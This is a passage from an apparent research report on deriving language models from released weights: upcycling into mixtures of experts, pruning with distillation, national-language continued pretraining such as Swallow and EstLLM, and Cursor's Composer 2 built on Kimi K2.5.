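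Liew and colleagues tried noise and partial changes to the weights in preliminary experiments and saw no advantage. The length of the runs may explain the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues varied how much of each expert they replaced, replacing 10 or 25% did well early on, and replacing half did best only later in runs of 150 billion tokens. The method helps actors with large budgets, who are also the most likely to approach the crossover. Nobody has yet tested whether Drop-Upcycling would have kept OLMoE's upcycled model ahead.

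Newer methods are designed to produce different experts without discarding so much. *SPRI* (2026) is meant for groups that lack the text for a long second stage. It breaks the parent's weights into mathematical components and gives different components to different experts. *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) freezes the parent's feed-forward block and learns a set of on-off switches for each expert, so that every expert is a different half of the same block. Running two experts takes about as much arithmetic as running the original block, and all the experts share one copy of the weights.

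*MoMa* (2024) suggests that expanding a model early in training can avoid the problem. It enlarged a 2.3-billion-parameter text-and-image model from one expert for each kind of input to four. Training the larger model from the start took 1.2 times as much compute as both stages combined, and the two-stage approach's lead grew throughout the run. This contradicts the finding that a dense stage never recovers the compute spent on it, perhaps because the early model hadn't settled yet, but outsiders rarely get a checkpoint from that early in training.

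### Models built by upcycling

Skywork-MoE is one of the largest documented cases. Kunlun built it from its own dense model, Skywork-13B, by giving it 16 experts, two of which are active for each token. The result has 146 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them per token. Muennighoff and colleagues also list MiniCPM, Alibaba's Qwen2 and, reportedly, Mistral's Mixtral as upcycled models, but note that their developers shared little about the process. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes copying the dense block into every expert and rescaling the outputs as part of its own model design.

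The best-documented recent example comes from Alibaba's international commerce division. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and built a model with 17.3 billion parameters that uses 0.86 billion per token. To get many small experts, they cut each feed-forward block into four slices and made 64 copies of each, giving 256 experts, eight of which are active for each token. They used Drop-Upcycling to make the copies differ, then trained the model on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages.

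That run is more than a thousand times longer than Liew and colleagues' 4 billion tokens, yet it took only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. If Alibaba trained the parent on 36 trillion tokens, the figure reported for the Qwen3 family, the parent took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, five times as much. Upcycling was therefore the sensible choice under Wei and colleagues' rule. In a trial with 100 billion tokens, the upcycled model learned much faster at first, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a from-scratch model trained on all 5.1 trillion tokens, so the parent's weights may have stopped helping long before the end.

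Kunlun and Alibaba upcycled their own companies' models, but an outsider needs only published weights, and the tools are now easy to get. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes upcycling as a built-in feature of NVIDIA's training library, including the steps that make the new model's initial output match the dense parent's. In 2025, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from an Alibaba release, but Huawei denied it.

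## Shrinking a large release into a family of smaller models

An actor can cut a large released model down to smaller ones that take less compute to run. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut Llama 2 7B to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, then continued pretraining each model on 50 billion tokens. The larger model averaged 56.7 on 11 tests, one point more than OpenLLaMA 3B v2, a model of similar size that another group had trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues estimate that they used about 3% as much compute as that training run.

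Pruning removes parts of a trained model. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that deleting individual weights leaves matrices with scattered gaps, which ordinary chips can't process efficiently. Structured pruning therefore removes whole units, which can be layers, attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block), neurons in the feed-forward blocks, or channels (positions in the list of numbers that every layer reads and writes).

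### Choosing what to cut

NVIDIA's recipe, called Minitron, is the most widely copied. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, developed it by cutting NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 and 4 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on 1,024 samples of text and score each head, neuron and channel by the average size of its output.
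2. Score each layer by how much perplexity rises without it, or by how little the layer changes its input.
3. Delete the lowest-scoring units, which leaves smaller matrices filled with the surviving weights.
4. Retrain 15 to 18 candidate shapes on 1.8 billion tokens each and keep the best.
5. Retrain that one for much longer to imitate the uncut model.

The scoring needs no training, so it takes little compute even for a large model. Xia and colleagues instead trained on-off switches for every unit together with the weights, which made the pruning stage about five times slower than ordinary training.

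Removing some of a model's layers can speed it up more than narrowing them, but can also reduce its accuracy more. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) reports NVIDIA's tests of both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with a target of 4.5 billion parameters. The version with half the layers ran 2.7 times as fast as the original but solved 16.8% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 48.6% for the original. The narrowed version ran 1.8 times as fast and solved 41.2%.

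In a mixture of experts, the natural unit to remove is an expert. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) gives the score that a method called REAP uses for expert j:

S_j = average of g_j(x) · ‖E_j(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to expert j

Here g_j is the router's weight for the expert and ‖E_j‖ is the size of the expert's output. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores, and the router chooses among the rest. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports that models keep high accuracy after a single round of deletion. The choice of score may matter little to an actor who can retrain the model for a long time, because *SlimQwen* (2026) found only minor differences between scoring methods after retraining at scale.

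### Learning from the uncut model's predictions

Xia and colleagues retrained their pruned models on raw text. Muralidharan and colleagues used distillation instead, in which the uncut model, called the teacher, reads the same text and the pruned model learns to assign the same probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · log( pᵢ(v) / qᵢ(v) )

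Here pᵢ(v) is the probability the teacher gives to vocabulary entry v at position i in a text of n tokens, and qᵢ(v) is the pruned model's probability for the same entry. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

The pruned model learns more from each token this way because it gets a target for every entry in the vocabulary (128,256 of them in Llama 3.1), while raw text shows only which token came next. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured herself a cup of" and continues with "tea". Training on the raw text raises the probability of "tea" and lowers that of "coffee", although "coffee" was equally reasonable, and the model needs many similar sentences to correct the error. The teacher has already learned from such sentences and supplies sensible probabilities for both words at once. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies NVIDIA's recipe to Polish, gives the same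 reason for using this loss alone.

The teacher has to process every token too, which takes about two operations per parameter. For a pruned model with N parameters, a teacher with Nₜ parameters and D tokens, the compute is therefore:

C = 6ND + 2NₜD

Xia and colleagues thought this extra compute was not worthwhile. Muralidharan and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from the 15B model. After training on 150 billion tokens of raw text, the pruned model scored 24.6 on MMLU, about what guessing would give. After distillation on 100 billion tokens, it scored 37.8. They treated the two runs as equal in compute, but by the formula above the distillation run used about 50% more. Even so, a model of the same size trained from random weights on 400 billion tokens, which took more compute than either run, reached only 26.2.

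### Scores and compute against models trained from scratch

Sreenivas and colleagues extended the recipe to released models whose training data they didn't have. They first trained the uncut model, which served as the teacher, on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own text, because a teacher gave worse guidance on text unlike the data it was originally trained on. Their best result came from cutting Mistral NeMo from 12 to 8 billion parameters.

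| Smaller model | Cut from | Retraining tokens | Score | Similar-sized model from scratch | Share of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 50 billion | 56.7 (average of 11 tests) | OpenLLaMA 3B v2, 1 trillion tokens: 55.7 | 3% |
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 94 billion | 63.8 (MMLU) | Nemotron-3 8B, 3.8 trillion tokens: 54.7 | 4% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 380 billion | 69.5 (MMLU) | Llama 3.1 8B, 15 trillion tokens: 65.3 | 5% |

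The last two percentages come from the formula above and include the teacher's share. For the Mistral model they also include the preparatory training of the teacher, which brings the total to about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed Meta's Llama Team reported, the 256 H100 chips that Sreenivas and colleagues used would need about four days for that much computation and about 80 days to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B.

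These comparisons make pruning look better than it is, because the models trained from scratch used different data, and some were older. *Small LLMs* (2026) ran a controlled experiment. It trained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of the model and retrained the rest on 50 billion, then tested it against models of the same shape trained from random weights. When pruning removed layers, the pruned model's loss was 2.54, compared with 2.64 for the from-scratch model after 50 billion tokens and 2.49 after 250 billion. By interpolation between those two figures on a logarithmic scale, a from-scratch model would need roughly 150 billion tokens to match the pruned one.

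The head start in that experiment is therefore about 100 billion tokens of training at the smaller size, or about a quarter of the compute used for the parent. Narrowing the layers gave a larger lead at 50 billion tokens (2.47 against 2.70). Released models have trained on far more than 200 billion tokens, so the head start they give is probably larger in FLOP. The experiment doesn't show whether it would still be a quarter of the parent's compute.

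### Llama-Nemotron and the search for an architecture

Minitron cuts every layer to the same width. Puzzle, a later NVIDIA method, lets the layers differ and chooses their shapes for a particular chip. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They allowed 6 versions of each attention block and 9 of each feed-forward block, from unchanged to completely removed. That gives 54 options per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models, too many to test.

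They therefore trained each replacement block separately to reproduce the output of the block it would replace, which took only about 1 billion tokens, and scored its quality. An optimisation program then picked one option per layer to get the best total score within limits on memory and speed. Because the blocks had not been trained together, the researchers finally distilled the assembled model from its parent.

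*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used Puzzle to make the two larger models in that family, cutting Llama 3.3 70B to 49 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion. NVIDIA retrained the 49-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. The 253-billion-parameter model received 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of ordinary continued pretraining, which took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, less than 1% of what Meta used for the parent. It scored 88.1 on MMLU, compared with the parent's 88.6, and 80.4 on a set of competition math problems, compared with 69.6. NVIDIA credits the continued pretraining with lifting the model past its parent. Nobody has trained a model of that size from scratch on the same data, so it is hard to measure how much compute this approach saved.

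### Two families from 2026

Mistral shrank its own 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 into models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how they pruned the model to 14 billion parameters, trained the result by distillation, then pruned that to 8 billion and repeated the process down to 3 billion, always with the 24B model as teacher. The models were trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Training the 14B model took between 4 and 13% of the compute used for Qwen 3 14B, including the compute used to run the teacher.

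The 14B model scored 82.0 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Its parent scored 82.7 and Qwen 3 14B scored 83.7. On the MATH test, the 14B model scored 67.6, against 62.0 for Qwen 3 14B. The smallest model scored 73.5 on MMLU-Redux, against 75.9 for the somewhat larger Qwen 3 4B. Mistral's retraining runs were at least ten times as long as Minitron's, so Mistral evidently thought a hundred billion tokens of retraining was too little for a competitive release.

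NVIDIA applied Puzzle to a mixture of experts in the same year. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) cut Nemotron-3-Super from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters, and its active parameters from 12.8 to 9.3 billion. They kept all the experts but made them narrower and activated fewer per token. They pruned in three rounds, distilling on 120 billion tokens along the way, then distilled on up to 200 billion more. The smaller model scored 82.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 83.8 for its parent, and served about twice as much text on the same machine.

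### What others can do with a single large release

Meta published Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and NVIDIA made the 4.5- and 253-billion-parameter versions itself. An outsider can likewise produce sizes a developer chose not to release and fit them to its own hardware, which matters most to actors who can't buy the best chips. Llama 3.3 70B, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 70 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, which leaves little room for the text it is processing. The 49B version leaves 31 gigabytes free and produces about five times as much text per second as the 70B model on a single H100.

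An outside group needs enough hardware to run the original model during retraining, but not enough to have trained it. It doesn't need the developer's data, and Puzzle needs only the original model's weights. Releasing only a post-trained version is also little obstacle, since the Llama-Nemotron models started from instruction-tuned releases. Liu and colleagues found that a post-trained teacher produced a small model that was better at mathematics and code than one produced by a base-model teacher.

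Developers can train several small models on one set of teacher predictions. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, trained versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on the saved predictions of their 8-billion-parameter model, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). The paper's text gives a total of 2.4 × 10²² FLOP for the whole family, but the entries in its compute table add up to 4.4 × 10²². The higher figure is 12% of the compute the paper reports for pretraining the 8B model.

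These methods differ from training on answers obtained from another company's model through a paid interface, which is also called distillation. An actor doing that inherits no weights and has to start from a model of its own. It usually sees only the words in the other model's answers, not the probabilities of all the alternatives, and the provider can limit or end its access. NVIDIA used both approaches for Llama-Nemotron. After the architecture search, it trained the models on answers it had sampled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It could have done that step equally well through an interface, but the pruning and the search required access to the weights.

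### Where shrinking reaches its limits

Distillation loss is lowest when the pruned model reproduces its teacher exactly, mistakes included, so distillation alone can't be expected to produce a model much better than its parent. An actor who wants a better model has to add other training. The 14B Ministral model scored 67.6 on MATH, against 55.8 for the base version of its 24B parent, but the post-trained teacher and new training text probably explain the gain. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell with size, from 79.3 for the parent to 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2 for the three smaller models. Using the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher in pretraining made the 14B model worse, so a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better small model.

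Performance drops quickly when an actor removes more than about half of a model. Muralidharan and colleagues found that cutting a model from 15 billion parameters to 4 billion in one step gave an MMLU score of 37.8, while stopping to retrain at 8 billion on the way gave 42.5. Their finished 4B model scored 58.6, compared with the parent's 66.6, but solved only 24.1% of GSM8K problems, half as many as the parent. Qwen2 1.5B, a much smaller model trained from scratch on 7 trillion tokens, solved 58.5%. Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, pruned from Llama 2 7B, matched other small models of its time but scored 26.4 on MMLU, close to guessing, where its parent had scored 46.6.

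Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage from pruning. *ShortOPD* (2026) warns that models can pass these tests after pruning but fail badly when they have to write their own answers. It cut a quarter of Qwen3-4B, then trained the pruned model on text it had written, with the original model as teacher. Pruning had lowered scores on mathematics, code and open-ended writing so far that this training raised them to about nine times their pruned level. *SKIM* (2026) reports a similar collapse at high pruning ratios in models that call software tools.

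More retraining doesn't always restore the performance lost to pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the version of Llama 3.1 8B from which NVIDIA had removed half the layers. After 94 billion tokens of distillation and some further tuning, it kept 49% of the original's score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test. The paper presents this result as suggestive because NVIDIA's data and methods differed from its own. The narrowed version of the same model kept far more of its math performance, so part of the loss comes from removing layers rather than from the size of the cut.

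## National-language models built on foreign weights

Many governments want a language model that works well in their own language and runs on machines they control. Released weights let them get one without paying for the original pretraining. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, tracks these efforts outside the United States and China in its Sovereign AI Index. The index includes projects that a government ties to national strategic interests and supports with substantial public money.

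### How many projects start from released weights

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, lists 184 projects, of which about 63 develop or adapt models. Twenty-one of these train a model from scratch, 25 name the released model they started from, and the starting point of at least 17 is unknown. Of the 25, 14 name Llama. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives an earlier count by a co-author of the CNAS index.

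| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 139 | 184 |
| Model projects | 50 | About 63 |
| Training from scratch | 17, plus 4 that also use a released base | 21 |
| Naming a released base | 23 | 25 |
| Uses of Llama | 14 | 14 |

Llama's total didn't change in those months. Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second place, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary on the June data. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in only one project before 2025, but by mid-2026 it was in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

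According to the same commentary, about 40% of model projects train from scratch, although 21 of 63 is a third. It also reports that the number of from-scratch projects has roughly doubled every year. But if January's four mixed projects are counted, there were already 21 in January, and the growth came earlier.

The index doesn't separate continued pretraining from lighter fine-tuning, and CNAS describes most countries' approach as fine-tuning on local data. So fewer than 25 national projects have probably done continued pretraining, unless many of the undisclosed ones have too.

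### Swallow, the early model for these projects

Japan's Swallow project showed in 2023 how much a national team could gain from building on a model trained mostly on English. Fujii and colleagues used a tenth of the project's 100 billion training tokens for English replay, split evenly between web text and scientific papers. They raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps, then lowered it gradually to a thirtieth of its peak.

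The Swallow team tested each model after roughly every 20 billion tokens. Japanese scores rose most over the first 20 billion and less with each later portion, but they were still rising near 100 billion. In ATLAS, from-scratch models overtook continued ones at much larger token counts, so these results don't show when a from-scratch model would have overtaken Swallow.

| Model size | Japanese average, Llama 2 | Japanese average, Swallow | English average, Llama 2 | English average, Swallow |
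|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.0 | 39.4 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 13 billion | 39.6 | 46.3 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| 70 billion | 48.3 | 55.3 | 62.7 | 60.4 |

Japanese ability improved by about the same amount at every model size, and knowledge of Japan improved most. On one set of Japanese factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter model went from 52.6 to 69.6. The largest model also lost the least English ability. Its score on English trivia fell from 82.4 to 77.6, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 62.7 to 48.4.

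Swallow outscored Japanese models trained from scratch by 8.4 to 17.4 points, but part of that lead came from Llama 2, the model it was built on. At 13 billion parameters, the two from-scratch models averaged 28.9 and 29.2 on the Japanese tests, while Llama 2 averaged 39.6 before the Swallow team trained it further. More than ten of the 17 points at that size therefore came from Meta's weights. At 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 led the from-scratch model by only one point, and further training in Japanese supplied the rest of Swallow's lead.

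The models trained from scratch did better on some kinds of question than their average scores suggest. On Japanese questions that require combining several facts, one scored 51.9, slightly above Swallow 13B's 50.6. They fell far behind in common-sense reasoning and arithmetic, where Llama 2's English pretraining evidently carried over. The released weights mostly saved the Swallow team from having to teach a model general abilities.

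Fujii and colleagues also found that adding Japanese vocabulary lowered summarisation scores by about 5 to 15%. Mixing in pairs of translated sentences raised translation scores by 9 to 24% into Japanese and 14 to 51% into English, but did not consistently improve performance on other tasks. The project has since repeated the process on newer releases, most recently Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

### An Estonian model from two different bases

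Smaller languages have much less text. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) used a national corpus of 8.6 billion tokens after cleaning. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 430 million parameters. They instead continued pretraining two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Apertus. A Swiss public project had trained Apertus from scratch on text in hundreds of languages.

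Estonian made up about a quarter of the main mixture. The rest was English, mathematics, code and instruction-style text, chosen to resemble what Meta has disclosed about Llama's training data. The Llama run used 47.9 billion tokens, including a warm-up phase on cleaner text.

| Base model | Estonian average before | Estonian average after | English average before | English average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
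| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 63.6 | 68.0 | 72.9 | 74.4 |

Apertus began with much better Estonian than Llama, but Llama overtook it after adaptation. Dorkin and colleagues conclude that a model's initial ability in a language doesn't reliably predict its ability after adaptation. Two base models are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to choose a base model by its current scores in the target language.

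The quality of the added text mattered more than its quantity. In a separate test with Estonian text alone, the national corpus raised Llama's average to 62.2, while a web collection almost twice the size raised it to 61.3. The researchers found many poor machine-translated sites in the web collection. With the full mixture, a second pass through the Estonian text raised the score only from 69.5 to 70.2, and a third raised it to 70.5. Human judges saw no improvement from the second pass.

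Continued pretraining on raw text had left the model without the instruction-following ability of Meta's post-trained version. After their own instruction tuning, the researchers restored more of it with a method called chat-vector merging. They subtracted the weights of Meta's base model from those of Meta's post-trained model and added half of the difference to their own:

θ_merged = θ_Estonian + 0.5 · (θ_instruct − θ_base)

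Here θ stands for a model's weights. The calculation takes almost no compute. It raised the instruction-following score from 51.7 to 61.4 in Estonian and from 75.3 to 81.7 in English. The English score is about the same as that of Meta's post-trained model. The method works only if the developer has published both the base and post-trained versions, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-OSS.

On an Estonian website where users compare anonymous answers, the merged model ranked level with much larger models, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It still scored lower than Meta's model on an English test of truthfulness (36.4 against 52.4). Dorkin and colleagues ran no safety tests in Estonian and warn users not to assume that Meta's safety training still works.

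### Slovene and European Portuguese

Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, put the amount of authentic Slovene text in existing corpora at about 40 billion tokens, compared with the 30 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 4. They therefore ruled out training from scratch and continued pretraining Gemma 3 12B on 140 billion tokens in three stages:

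1. They trained on matching English and Slovene texts, including an English Wikipedia that they had translated by machine, to link the two languages in the model.
2. They trained on general text in Slovene, English, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian. The English served as replay, and the other three languages are close relatives of Slovene.
3. They trained on their best text in sequences of up to 131,000 tokens, so that the model would keep Gemma's ability to read long documents.

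The team converted scanned newspapers, books and university theses into text to get more Slovene training data. The finished model, GaMS3, won over 60% of its decided comparisons on a Slovene site like the Estonian one. Gemma 3 12B won 42.6%, but had received only 168 votes.

Other results favour less continued pretraining. The larger Gemma 3 27B ranked above GaMS3 on a set of Slovene tests, though the team had not adapted it to Slovene. Two earlier GaMS models, with only 15 to 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, also did slightly better than GaMS3 on the comparison site. Vreš and colleagues attribute this mainly to GaMS3's Slovene sounding more like a machine translation, and they plan to use less translated text.

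Portugal wanted a model for European Portuguese, which has far less text online than Brazilian Portuguese. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) reworked the final phase of pretraining of EuroLLM-9B, a model that European researchers had trained from scratch. They filtered 195 terabytes of the Portuguese web archive down to 5.8 billion tokens, discarding Brazilian sites. This was about 5% of their 107-billion-token training mixture. They also replayed 40 billion tokens from EuroLLM's original training mixture, whereas the Estonian team had to approximate Llama's.

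Amalia, which was built on a European base model, roughly matched similar models on translated tests and did substantially better than them on tests written for European Portuguese. Simplício and colleagues also used more than 500 million tokens of Portuguese instruction data in post-training, so the improvement can't be credited to the web archive alone. They produced much of that data with Gemma 3 27B, an American model that they considered the best open model for European Portuguese.

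### Projects in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Wealthier governments have also used foreign weights. Saudi Arabia's national Arabic model, ALLaM, starts from Llama, according to Consensus Drift. The index lists Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, among the users of Qwen. It dates projects by their announcement, which for SEA-LION was late 2023, so it doesn't show when SEA-LION adopted Qwen. It also doesn't show how much further pretraining the developers did.

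The United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon models from scratch but has also built on foreign weights. The most recent Falcon model listed in a comparison by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, was trained on about 256 Nvidia H100 chips. In September 2025, an Emirati university and the technology group G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Lack of money alone therefore doesn't explain why governments use foreign weights.

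### What the projects save

The published chip times roughly indicate the compute involved. The table adds estimates from the 6ND rule, assuming one pass through each mixture. It also includes A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom trained under a South Korean government programme for models made from scratch.

| Model | Starting weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Reported chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
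| EstLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 10,592 hours (AMD) |
| Amalia | EuroLLM-9B | 107 billion | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 20,480 hours (H100) |
| GaMS3 | Gemma 3 12B | 140 billion | 1.0 × 10²² | About 180,000 hours (mostly A100) |
| A.X K1 | Random | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 to 2.7 million hours (H200) |

A.X K1 is a much larger mixture-of-experts model, with 519 billion parameters, so the gap reflects its size as well as the savings from starting with existing weights. Apertus 8B is a fairer comparison. Its pretraining took roughly 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the paper on its distilled versions, or about 160 times as much as the Estonian run on Llama. However, Apertus serves hundreds of languages, so that compute can be spread across all of them.

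Sharing the cost of a multilingual model leaves little of the training for each language. According to Vreš and colleagues, Slovene made up 1% of the non-English text in EuroLLM's training mixture, or less than half a percent of the whole. EuroLLM and Apertus both did poorly on the Slovene tests. A multilingual model trained from scratch therefore doesn't remove the need for national adaptation, but it can serve as the base for it, as EuroLLM did in Portugal.

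The savings in money are harder to measure. Portugal's recovery plan gave Amalia 5.5 million euros, according to *AMALIA was officially launched and is now ready for open use*, a page by INESC-ID, one of the project's research partners. The Government of Portugal's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal’s potential* (2026) reports another 1.5 million for 2027, but gives the first figure as 5.5 billion, evidently a mistake. Lawfare puts the cost of Taiwan's TAIDE, which fine-tunes Llama 2 and Llama 3, at 7.4 million dollars.

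Compute for the final run was probably a small part of Amalia's budget. At an assumed 3 dollars per chip-hour, its pretraining run would cost about 61,000 dollars, roughly 1% of the total. Experiments add to that cost. The Estonian team used about 100,000 chip-hours in all, nearly ten times as many as its main Llama run. Even so, much of a national project's money probably goes to researchers, data, testing and software, which a team training from scratch would also have to pay for. There is no comparable official figure for a from-scratch model, because SK Telecom bought its own chips and the A.X K1 budget is undisclosed.

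### What remains dependent on the supplier

A government that has downloaded a model's weights can run and modify them without the developer's permission for each use, which it can't do with a model offered only through a paid interface. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers foreign open models significantly better than foreign proprietary ones for middle powers, but says that relying on models such as Llama and DeepSeek's may still leave these countries dependent.

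Some of that dependence comes from developers not disclosing details of their training data. Dorkin and colleagues had to guess the composition of Llama's training data, and Vreš and colleagues didn't know how much Slovene text Google had used for Gemma. Neither team could check the data for political bias, copyrighted text or personal information. Further training can make a model better at Estonian or Slovene without removing what it learned from the original data. Fully open models such as Apertus reduce this problem because their developers publish the data as well as the weights.

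Licences can also restrict what governments do with the finished model. Consensus Drift found that projects that build on a released base model generally publish their own under the same licence. In the January count, 26 of the 50 model projects had permissive licences and 11 had published weights with restrictions, such as required attribution or a ban on commercial use.

The supply of new releases is less certain than access to old ones. After Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen, according to Consensus Drift. Neither company can withdraw weights that others have already downloaded, but a national project needs newer base models to keep up. An earlier Estonian model built on Llama 2 7B averaged 51.7 on the Estonian tests,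 while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.0 with no Estonian adaptation, though the older Estonian model still did better on some of the tests.

A government could protect itself by training its own model from scratch, and CNAS says more countries are doing so because they fear being cut off. These models are far behind the strongest ones, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be good enough for particular jobs. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

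The Estonian experiment gives a rough estimate of the performance lost by switching to such a base. After continued pretraining, the Apertus version was only 1.5 points behind the Llama version in Estonian and one point behind in English. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the Llama version with chat-vector merging solved 77.3% of the GSM8K school problems and the Apertus version, also with merging, solved 55.9%. At this size, a country could give up Llama with little loss in its own language but would lose much of the mathematical ability that came with Meta's weights.

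## Companies that train further on the largest released models

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, released Composer 2, a programming model that it had trained further from Kimi K2.5, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. It has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Cursor says it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5. National projects, by contrast, usually add only a small fraction of the compute used to train their base models.

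### How Cursor chose its base

Cursor considered three large Chinese releases, according to its research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team tested each model's knowledge of programming libraries and its ability to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and measured its total loss on Cursor's private code. Summing the loss over the same text, instead of averaging it per token, let the team compare models with different vocabularies.

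| Model | Programming knowledge | Error in reconstructing files | Total loss on Cursor's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but the team chose Kimi K2.5 for its generally strong results and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team deliberately ignored tests of coding agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools, because reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much. On Cursor's own agent benchmark, the unmodified GLM-5 scored 42.7 and the unmodified Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. Like the Estonian team, Cursor assumed that a base model's current scores on the target task do little to predict its scores after adaptation. Without a Composer model built on DeepSeek V3.2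 or GLM-5, nobody can tell whether Kimi K2.5 was the best choice.

### Continued pretraining, then reinforcement learning

Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of mostly code, in three phases:

1. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens.
2. It trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000 tokens, to extend the length of text the model could handle.
3. It finished with a short round of instruction tuning on selected coding tasks.

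Large-scale reinforcement learning then updated all the model's weights. The model made several attempts at each programming task in a sealed copy of a codebase, using the same tools it would later use in Cursor's product. The training also penalized long answers, more steeply on easy tasks than on hard ones.

The team tested whether continued pretraining still mattered after reinforcement learning, using a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. It trained the model further with three amounts of compute, each a fixed multiple of the one before, then gave all three versions the same small round of instruction tuning and an identical reinforcement-learning run. The versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Rush's summary in *A technical report on Composer 2* is that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

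Three versions of one small model are weak evidence for "reliably". The team also compared rewards after a fixed number of steps, so a longer reinforcement-learning run might have narrowed the gap. The relationship evidently holds better within one model than between models, since Cursor didn't pick DeepSeek V3.2 even though it had the lowest loss on Cursor's code. Still, the test is a rare controlled comparison of how continued pretraining and reinforcement learning interact, and it suggests that the knowledge in the base weights still matters after heavy post-training.

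Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to pick solutions it could already find, in which case the base model would limit how good the result could be. The Cursor team tested for this by giving the model several attempts at each task and counting the best one. That score rose during training along with the average, and the team concluded that the model was learning to solve new problems. This is plausible but not certain, because the score would also rise if training only made rare solutions more common, so that one the base model found once in thousands of attempts now appeared within a handful.

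### Scores against the base

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5, Cursor's previous model | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

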